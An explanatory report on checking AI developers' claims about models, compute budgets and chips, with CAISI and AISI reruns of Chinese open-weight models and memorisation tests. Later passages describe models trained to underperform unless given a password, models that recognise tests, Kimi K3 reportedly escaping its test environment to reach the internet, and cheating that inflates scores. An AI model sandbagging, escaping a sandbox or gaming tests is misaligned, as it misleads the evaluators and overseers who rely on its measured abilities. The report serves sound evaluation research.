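# Checking What AI Developers in Rival Countries Say About Their Models, Budgets and Chips

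## What developers claim and what it takes to check a claim

Verifying an AI claim means checking what a developer states about its models, spending or hardware against evidence that does not rest on the developer's word alone. Customers and investors act on such statements, and so do foreign governments, which have to judge the progress of companies in rival countries without being able to audit them. Governments have also begun to consider agreements that would limit or steer AI development. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether each state can tell if the others comply.

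No one can yet check some of the claims developers make about their models. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, even developers find many properties of their own models hard to verify, because the methods for reading a model's inner workings are inadequate. The brief describes better prospects for checking how much computing a developer uses, where the hardware is, where the training data came from and whether the developer followed a testing protocol. Much of the difficulty comes from the brief's condition that a check must not compromise the system's security or reveal its owner's proprietary information.

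### Models, chips and units

The AI models discussed here are very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights, with code that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets these numbers, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, divides it into two stages. Pretraining gives the model its ability to compress text, and so to predict it. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. Running the finished model for users is called inference. Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights, while the developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access to its outputs.

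Researchers measure the work of training in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. A common rule of thumb multiplies three numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that the model reads, and active parameters are those it uses for any one token. Converting operations into chip time requires the chip's peak speed and its utilisation, the share of that speed that a real training run achieves. For example, a model with 100 billion active parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 35% utilisation, performs 3.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so the run takes about 4.8 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour). On 2,000 chips, that is a little over three months. Multiplying the GPU-hours by an hourly rental price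 gives a cost in dollars.

Model size, training data, chip count and budget therefore constrain one another, so when a developer publishes several of them, outsiders can start by checking whether the figures are consistent. Regulators also use FLOP to set thresholds, which *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives as 10²⁵ in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ in the US AI Diffusion Framework.

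### Scores, budgets and hardware

Test scores are the claims that reach the public most often. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its open-weight model V4 Pro in April 2026, it reported results about level with those of American models that were two months old. About a week later, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation that found V4 Pro level with an American model that was eight months old (CAISI, 2026).

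Developers state training budgets in dollars or in FLOP. The best-known dollar figure is DeepSeek's, about $5.6 million for the final training run of its earlier model V3. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the American developer Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models it released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

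Hardware claims cover which chips a developer used and how many. DeepSeek disclosed that it trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained its model LongCat-2.0 entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", meaning large clusters of chips designed specifically for AI.

Hardware claims are sensitive because of US export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, built the H800 to comply with an earlier version of the rules. Its newer Blackwell chips need a licence for export to China, and nobody has reported one. Even so, American officials worried in mid-2026 that Chinese firms had acquired Blackwells through overseas subsidiaries, and new guidance aimed to close that gap (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*). A Chinese developer that names its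 chips may therefore give investigators evidence about its suppliers, even if its own use of the chips broke no rule.

### Who gains from a false figure

A developer courting customers and investors gains from reporting high scores and a low budget, since cheap training looks like skill. A party to an agreement that limits training also gains from reporting low compute, but it benefits when its model looks weak, because a weak model attracts less scrutiny. A developer using restricted chips gains from saying nothing about its hardware or from naming older chips.

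A company that wants to sell its model has to show what the model can do, which gives it some reason not to hide capability. A military laboratory with no customers has no such incentive. Vanity and evasion both give developers reason to report low compute figures, so low figures need closer checking than high ones.

Kaplan's figure falls just on the convenient side of a threshold that regulators have used. That is no evidence against it, but outsiders have little to check it against. In the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov recalled an earlier guess that the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 50,000 H100 chips' worth of computing. After the announcement, Nesov cut this to about 25,000 chips' worth, relying on Anthropic's statement and adjusting assumptions about prices and efficiency to fit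 it. Nesov also noticed the word "most", which means Anthropic's largest models could have used more.

States and companies also have innocent reasons for secrecy. Harack (2026) explains in *AI Verification* that states fear rivals will find weaknesses in their industrial or military systems, and companies fear losing the ideas behind their lead. Kaplan remarks that laboratories rarely share even the kind of data that Anthropic and OpenAI published in late 2026 on how their pretraining had improved. A refusal to disclose is weak evidence of a violation unless the party had promised to disclose.

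Those who check claims have interests too. CAISI is part of the US government, and DeepSeek's main competitors are American. To guard against the suspicion that it picked tests that favoured them, CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) before it saw the results. DeepSeek's weights are also public, so anyone who doubts the results, including in China, can repeat the public part of the evaluation.

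### What a demonstration can prove

A developer can prove that its model solves a certain kind of programming problem by letting a skeptic set new problems and watch the model solve them repeatedly. No comparable test can show that a model is unable to do something, or that a company used no more than 10²⁵ FLOP on a training run. A checker would have to know what the model does under every prompt and with every set of tools, or what every chip available to the company was doing.

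A poor result is hard to interpret. The model may lack the ability, the tester may have elicited it poorly, or the developer may have trained the model to underperform. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, token budgets and scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and steps). If two competent testers can get different scores from a model that was not trained to underperform, a low score is weak evidence of what a model can do when it may have been.

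Even a successful check proves less than it may seem to. The test answers may have been in the model's training data. If the developer runs the test on its own servers, the doubter cannot be sure which model produced the answers. And a demonstration shows only what is possible, which may not be what happened. If a second company repeated DeepSeek's training run at the stated price, it would show that the price was achievable, but DeepSeek could still have spent several times as much before reaching that result.

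Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that tests of public products do not reach systems a developer never released, such as a model used for cyber attacks or in an internal research programme. This limit matters more for treaties than for trade. To support a claim that a party is not doing something forbidden, they propose that the party (the prover) declare all its large-scale computing. The party checking the claim (the verifier) then checks whether permitted activities account for all of it. If they do, no computing is left for a forbidden activity. Baker and colleagues propose counting chips because electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up too little space to find. The UN Scientific Advisory Board makes a similar case and adds that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

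### Correctness and completeness

Accounting of this kind requires a declaration to be correct, meaning everything in it is true, and complete, meaning it leaves nothing out. Nuclear inspectors have long used this distinction. In 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks states' declarations of their nuclear material, uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq. In 1995 its Board reaffirmed that comprehensive safeguards agreements should provide for verifying both correctness and completeness, according to a U.S. Department of Energy timeline.

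Even there, completeness is still the harder of the two to check. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports the IAEA's findings for the 137 states that had accepted both comprehensive safeguards and a protocol giving inspectors wider access. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had any undeclared material.

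For AI, Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. The verifier has to establish that the declared work took place as described, establish that it obeyed the rules, rule out undeclared work on declared chips, and rule out undeclared chips. A regime is roughly as strong as its weakest part, since a cheat will choose the route with the lowest risk. A verifier that would catch nine in ten false entries but only three in ten hidden clusters should therefore expect to catch about three in ten cheats.

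In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies make this sort of declaration through a database that accounts for all the computing they use, workload by workload, in GPU-hours. Even if every row were accurate, the total would be wrong if a company left out a cluster. They judge the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, but argue that further auditing could hold the error to about 6% under serious attempts to cheat.

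A true statement can also be incomplete. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, but the model fell behind on tests that DeepSeek's report did not feature. Compute figures can be incomplete too. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, synthetic data and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Rules often leave that compute uncounted, so two honest companies could report very different totals for the same project.

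Completeness matters more when a capable model needs less computing. At the chip speed assumed above, performing 10²⁶ FLOP in three months takes about 36,000 chips. Performing 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 3,600, which would be much easier to hide. backslashN read Anthropic's announcement as bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Nesov replied that it depends on how much computing the dangerous capabilities turn out to need, which nobody has established.

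### Three levels of access

Without cooperation, an outsider must rely on satellite images, trade and court records, job advertisements and whatever an intelligence service can collect. This evidence is mainly about hardware. It can reveal a large data centre and help estimate its capacity, but Baker and colleagues warn that locating a building is far from enough to know what its chips compute.

Outsiders can check much more once a model is released. CAISI ran V4 Pro without needing anyone's permission, on chips it chose and with the settings DeepSeek recommended. Published weights may also carry traces of how the developer made them. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a forensic analysis from November 2026, recovered remnants of the random numbers that training starts from, then searched for hardware configurations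 that reproduce them. Six recent models from DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies matched Blackwell chips. In 24 cases where a developer had publicly named its hardware, the method gave the same answer. A match identifies the kind of chip on which training started. It is evidence, but not proof, that the same kind of chip was used for the rest of training, and it does not show where the chips were or how the company got them. Meituan's released weights had no Nvidia fingerprint, which is consistent with its statement but does not confirm it.

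Outsiders can check less about a closed model sold to the public than about one with published weights. Anyone can question the closed model, but the developer controls the system that produces the answers and may recognise a test from the questions or the tester's internet address.

Outsiders cannot see a developer's budgets, failed runs or unreleased models unless it cooperates inside the company and its data centres, through logs, interviews, signed reports from the chips or repetition of part of the work. Such cooperation has limits even between willing parties in one country. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence on how far AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying that publication could help other developers catch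 up. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material, but readers cannot check much of the evidence themselves.

A rival government would not accept that arrangement, and a developer would be even less willing to open its files to a rival government. Harack suggests using hardware that runs an agreed test on private data and releases only the result. Nvidia already sells versions of it in its recent chips. Harack thinks these are probably good enough for commercial models, but warns against relying on them to withstand a determined attack by a state as capable as the United States or China.

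## Running the tests again on released models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, others can check its test scores by running the tests themselves. CAISI has done this for a series of Chinese models since 2025. Its clearest account of the procedure is *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026.

### How a rerun works

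CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and ran them on cloud servers it controlled. It sent no questions to Z.ai's paid service or to other companies that host the model, so Z.ai could not see the questions and CAISI knew which model was answering them.

A tester then has to set the model up as its developer intended. CAISI used Z.ai's recommended settings for how much text GLM-5.2 can take in, how long its answers can be and how random its word choices are. CAISI also had to choose a numerical precision. Storing each weight in fewer bits makes a model cheaper to run but can make it slightly worse. CAISI used the 8-bit version rather than the 16-bit one because Z.ai seemed to serve the 8-bit version to users. It ran the maths tests with a prompt that Z.ai supplied, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

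A mistake in any of these settings could make a good model look weak. To check for this, CAISI reproduced two scores that Z.ai had published, on the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond and the maths benchmark AIME 2026. When a tester can match the developer's score on one test, a large gap on another is less likely to come from a faulty setup. But both benchmarks consist of self-contained questions with short answers, so matching the scores would not reveal a fault that appears only when the model has to use tools over many steps.

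After confirming the setup, the tester can run tests that the developer did not choose. Ideally, some would be held-out tests, whose questions the developer has never had access to.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks

CAISI took the same steps with DeepSeek V4 Pro. It ran the model on Nvidia H200 and B200 chips in the cloud, matched DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score, and compared V4 Pro with American models on nine benchmarks in five areas. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was about two months old at the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as V4 Pro.

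| Area | Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| Software | PortBench | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| Maths | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97 | 92 | 100 |
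| Maths | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Maths | SMT 2025 | 96 | 94 | 99 |

CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hacking puzzles, from a subset of the puzzles. Two of the nine benchmarks are held-out tests. One is the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-2, the ARC Prize Foundation's set of reasoning puzzles. A few outside parties may have seen that part. The other is PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published. In PortBench, a model has to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language, and hidden test cases check whether the new version works.

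DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6, and CAISI's results nearly agree on six of the nine tests. V4 Pro scored higher than Opus 4.6 on four of those six, one point lower on GPQA-Diamond and five points lower on SWE-Bench Verified. Most of the gap comes from CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, which DeepSeek's report did not feature and where V4 Pro trailed by 14 to 17 points. Whether V4 Pro was two months behind or eight therefore depends largely on whether those three tests belong in the comparison.

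There is a good case for including these tests, since a model's buyers and rivals both want to know how it handles long tasks and unfamiliar problems. CAISI committed to its list in advance, so it cannot have added them after seeing V4 Pro fail, but it could have chosen tests it expected to be hard for Chinese models. Memorised answers may explain part of the pattern, but V4 Pro did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, as well as on the two held-out tests.

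### From nine scores to one number

To turn these percentages into a lag in months, CAISI needs a single measure of ability. It adapts one from educational testing, item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The probability p that a model solves a task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has an even chance of success. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are e^(θ − δ), so a given increase in θ multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties together from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, and gives each of the five areas equal weight. It publishes the abilities on a scale where an increase of 200 points triples the odds.

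V4 Pro has 800 points on this scale and GPT-5.5 has 1260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so the 460-point difference gives GPT-5.5 roughly twelve times V4 Pro's odds on any given task (3^2.3 is about 12.5). CAISI's later reports describe the scale as tenfold per 400 points, which would make it about fourteen times. If V4 Pro solves a task 50% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. If V4 Pro solves it 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it nearly 60% of the time. But if V4 Pro solves it 90% of the time, GPT-5.5's rate rises only to 99%, which is why the two models score almost the same on the maths tests.

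The factor of twelve applies to single tasks. On ARC-AGI-2 as a whole, the odds of success implied by scores of 46% and 79% differ by a factor of only 4.4, because the average includes tasks that both models solve easily and tasks that neither can solve.

CAISI found V4 Pro closest to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. V4 Pro scored 800 points with a margin of error of 28, which is small next to the 199 points separating it from Opus 4.6. But that margin excludes uncertainty about which tests to use. The method also assumes that models differ only in overall strength. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three maths tests and lost clearly on the hacking puzzles, so a tester who gave more weight to maths would have found a shorter lag.

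### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Two months later CAISI found a smaller gap. It judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability fell between that of two newer Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but on PortBench it scored 41.7% against 60.7% for Opus 4.8. The standard errors are 4.5 and 4.0 points, or about 6 points on the difference, so the 19-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. On GPQA-Diamond the two models effectively tied, scoring 91.4% and 90.9% with errors of 2 points each.

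CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. They published a preliminary assessment on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before its deadline for releasing the weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They could run only a selection of hacking tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3.

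One of these was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

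The other was a cyber range, a simulated company network that a model has to break into. This one has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached 28.5. K3 completed all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten. A defender may care more about that one success than about the average, since an attacker can keep trying. However, the range had no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alarms.

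UK AISI / CAISI also estimated K3's hacking ability on the common scale, but the estimate was based only on ExploitBench, so its margin of error was wider than for other models. The assessment can't be used to judge K3's ability in maths, science or general programming.

### Why careful testers get different scores

CAISI reported GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score as 21.4% on 8 July, with a standard error of 0.9 points, and the joint assessment reported it as 24% two weeks later. Chance may explain some of the difference, but small changes in a test setup can also easily move a score by a few points.

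When a retest gives a different score from the developer's, the scaffold and the token budget are two common causes. CAISI runs its programming and hacking tests with a simple general-purpose agent and allows each attempt the equivalent of 500,000 or a million tokens, depending on the benchmark. A developer may use a scaffold tuned to its own model and let the model work for longer. The effect can be large. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study that measured the length of the hacking tasks a model could handle, in hours of human work. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million.

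Testers can also score the same answers differently. On ARC-AGI-2, CAISI averages over tasks, while the ARC Prize Foundation combines results in another way. A commenter on *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis of the lag, noted that CAISI gave Opus 4.6 63% and GPT-5.5 79%, while the foundation's official scores were about 69% and 85%. CAISI gave V4 Pro 46%, which is 17 points behind its own score for Opus 4.6 but 23 points behind the official one.

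Test results can also depend on who hosts the model. Some testers want to keep private questions away from Chinese developers but do not run the models themselves, so they pay a third company to host them. According to *How far behind are open models*, bugs at such companies can subtly degrade a model, which would make Chinese models look further behind on private tests in particular. CAISI avoids this by using its own servers.

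Finally, many benchmarks are small. OTIS-AIME-2025 has 30 problems, so V4 Pro's lead of five points over Opus 4.6 comes to about one and a half problems.

### Estimates of the lag

In 2026, estimates of how far the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones ranged from about three to about ten months. Most of these estimates compared open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. Comparing models by country has given much the same results, because most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

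*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found the shortest lag. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up its score on an index of general capability from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, then found the first publicly available closed model to score at least as high. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that because no better open-weight model appeared. A lag measured on the day of a release will therefore be shorter than one measured just before the next release.

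Epoch AI, a research group with its own index of general capability, found that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026. It found a longer lag on a version of the index restricted to cybersecurity, which Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), which put it six to seven months behind in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026) warned in *The Epoch Brief* that some scores on this index rest on only a few tests.

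AISI's results suggest that the lag also depends on task length. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) covered 70 short tasks, each testing a specific hacking skill, and a smaller set of cyber ranges. On the short tasks GLM-5.2 matched models four months older, and on the ranges it matched one nearly seven months older. AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks. In December it found that the gap had broadly held. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's October model matched an Anthropic model from June on three new ranges.

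The measured lag between closed and open-weight models is longest on private tests. *How far behind are open models* used 17 benchmarks and set several score thresholds on each. For each threshold, it measured the time between the first closed model passing and the first open-weight model passing. The lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The eight-month lag CAISI found for V4 Pro is therefore in line with other testers' results on private tests.

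There is less agreement about the trend. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* read CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap and pointed out that Artificial Analysis's data showed a steady one. The LessWrong analysis found that the gap had grown since January 2025, while AISI found that it had narrowed in hacking. Part of the problem is that tests age. If every new model scores 97% on an old test, any gap will look closed. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so it is a mistake to use one fixed set of benchmarks for models of all years.

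A performance gap given as a single percentage also depends heavily on which tests go into it, and it does not convert into months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record, but V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 3 points on one maths test and by 34 on PortBench.

These figures can all be correct, because they measure different things. Someone choosing a model for routine work can reasonably use the public tests and assume a lag of three to six months. A government that wants to know how well a rival's models will handle unfamiliar problems should give more weight to the private tests. All the estimates are based on public release dates, but as Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

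### Trusting a rival government's private tests

The private tests are also the ones DeepSeek cannot check. It has never seen PortBench, so it has to trust an American agency to have set fair tasks and scored them correctly. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek models in September 2025, covering 19 benchmarks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted" (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). The Decoder commented that CAISI probably has its own political agenda.

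American politicians have raised doubts too. In August 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick about CAISI (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), which had lost two directors since April, one of them after four days in the job. Khanna cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on censorship in Chinese models, and asked Lutnick to justify reported decisions to block it from releasing model assessments. If those reports are right, a commitment to a fixed list of benchmarks cannot solve the problem, because it stops CAISI from dropping an awkward test from an evaluation but does not stop a superior from withholding the whole evaluation.

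In CAISI's favour, it has published results in which Chinese models beat American ones. It found V4 Pro cheaper to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. In December 2025 it evaluated an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, and reported a score of 93.1% on SMT 2025, compared with 91.8% for GPT-5. Other testers also support some of its main findings. AISI independently found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles come from a foundation outside the government. A sceptic in Beijing could still object that all of these testers are American or from allied countries.

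CAISI has so far promised only a detailed description of PortBench. Once the benchmark is too old to be useful, CAISI would lose little by also publishing the tasks and the scoring code. DeepSeek or anyone else could then repeat the test on V4 Pro's published weights.

China could also run private tests of its own. Its institutes do evaluate models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes safety tests by one of them, CAICT, but those tests are of Chinese models. Nothing prevents a Chinese institute from testing Amazon's Ergo or OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss as CAISI tested V4 Pro. But the strongest American models are closed, so it would have to test those through their developers' services.

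### American claims that did not fully hold up

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard and mostly unpublished maths problems from Epoch AI. When OpenAI released o3 the following April, Epoch AI tested the public version and got about 10%. The first figure may still have been correct, but for a system that customers could not buy. OpenAI had allowed more computing per question in its own test, the two tests used different versions of the problem set, and the released model was not identical to the one OpenAI had tested in December.

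In April 2025 Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and advertised the model's second place on LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Meta had earned that rank with an experimental version tuned for conversation, which it had not released. When LMArena added the released version, it ranked around 32nd. Because the weights were public, anyone could see that the two models behaved differently.

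Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model with a reputation for hacking skill, was harder for outsiders to check. Ho (2026) compiled the public evidence on it in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* CAISI's tests, published in July, supported much of the reputation. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5, but it trailed GPT-5.5 on CTF-Archive-Diamond, 65.6% to 70.5%.

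### Testing a model through its developer's service

An outsider with an ordinary account can give a closed model new problems and record its prices, speed and refusals. If the model solves the problems, the developer's control of the servers matters little, because some system the developer runs clearly has the ability.

Testing a model through its developer's service sends every question to the developer, so a private test used this way is no longer fully private. *How far behind are open models* notes this problem with ARC-AGI-2, and a related one with FrontierMath, where OpenAI had access to problems. Any advantage from this goes to the closed models, which are mostly American, and would make the Chinese lag look longer than it is.

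Many closed models also run behind filters that block dangerous requests, so a tester who asks for a working attack may be measuring the filter rather than the model. In its July evaluation, CAISI avoided this by testing versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the filters switched off. The public cannot use those versions, so a Chinese institute with an ordinary account would probably get lower hacking scores for the same models. It could repeat CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, but not those of the American models.

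The developer can also replace a model without notice, change its hidden instructions or send some requests to a cheaper version. Asking the same questions every week may show that something has changed, but it won't show what changed.

### Why a score is only a lower bound

A model that succeeds at a task without cheating can do the task, but a failure may only mean that the tester did not elicit the model's best performance. Testers rarely have time to elicit it thoroughly. AISI says that its setup probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it did not try adjustments specific to them. It also cannot tell whether a model that stalls partway through a cyber range lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. Better scaffolding might fix the second problem without any change to the model.

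Refusals can also hide a model's ability. V4 Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but AISI got past this by asking again. CAISI left GLM-5.2's safeguards in place, although anyone with the weights can remove those safeguards. The model's hacking scores therefore show what it does as released, and a version without the safeguards might score higher.

Cheating, by contrast, raises scores. Khanna's letter describes a test in August in which Kimi K3 escaped its testing environment and reached the open internet, and quotes a researcher who said the model lacked guardrails against cheating. A tester who looks only at final scores could mistake a stolen answer for a solution, so someone has to read the records of how the model reached its answers.

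A model that recognises a test is harder to assess. Benchmark tasks tend to be tidier than real work, and a model may notice this and behave differently. A developer that wanted its model to look weak could also train it to fail on anything resembling a known benchmark. In a 2024 experiment, Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained models to do well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. Ordinary prompts did not reveal the hidden ability, but a little further training on good example solutions often restored it.

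Anyone who has a model's weights can try the same remedy. A customer of a hosted service can try it only if the developer sells further training, and then only on the developer's terms. The remedy also depends on having good examples to train on. There may be none for tasks that the tester's own experts cannot do, and in the experiment, the method was less reliable without them.

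## Testing whether a score reflects memorised answers

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can make a model look stronger than it is. Rerunning the test with the same questions cannot reveal this, because whatever the model memorised is still in its weights. CAISI matched DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score for V4 Pro, but it would have done so just as well if the model had memorised the answers.

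### How test questions reach training data

Developers train models on text from the web, where people post benchmarks, solutions and discussions of both. Many developers filter out documents that share long runs of words with a known test, but filters can have bugs, and they miss reworded questions. According to *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026), reworded questions can arrive by accident through online discussions, or through distillation (training on another model's outputs) if those outputs closely resemble test questions. A dishonest developer can also reword the questions on purpose, which raises its scores without leaving any matching text.

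Contamination may raise a score only slightly. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on web text containing up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Ten copies or fewer made little difference to the share of problems solved, but scores jumped at about 100 copies. The gains vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorised solutions without getting better at maths. Training on more fresh text weakened the effect. The largest model had only 344 million parameters, and larger models benefited more from the same number of copies, so a frontier model might need fewer copies for the same gain.

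A checker has to show both that the model trained on the test questions and that this raised its score. The most direct way to show the first is to search the training data, although a match doesn't always mean the model saw the questions. For example, the test may quote a Wikipedia article that the model trained on. Usually only the developer can search the data, so outsiders have to look for traces of the questions in the model itself.

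### Completing a truncated question

One test, which needs only the model's text output, is to give the model the first part of a question and check whether it reproduces the rest word for word. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), most of them at Fudan University in Shanghai, used this test on Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. For comparison, they also tested Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model completed exactly when given the first 60%.

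| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. The last two benchmarks serve as a control because they are newer than Qwen2.5. If Qwen were just good at guessing how maths problems continue, it should have completed some of these too. On LiveMathBench, it completed none of the questions and answered 2% correctly.

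The completion rate depends on where the tester cuts the question. Llama completed 17.8% of MATH-500 questions when given the first 80% of each, probably because short endings are easier to guess. A raw completion rate is therefore weak evidence of memorisation without a comparison model and newer questions.

Earlier research had found that reinforcement learning raised Qwen's MATH-500 score even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues reproduced this result, then repeated the training on freshly generated arithmetic problems, where only correct rewards reliably improved performance. They concluded that the random rewards had led Qwen to recall memorised answers on MATH-500. The gains from correct rewards show that a contaminated model can still learn to solve new problems.

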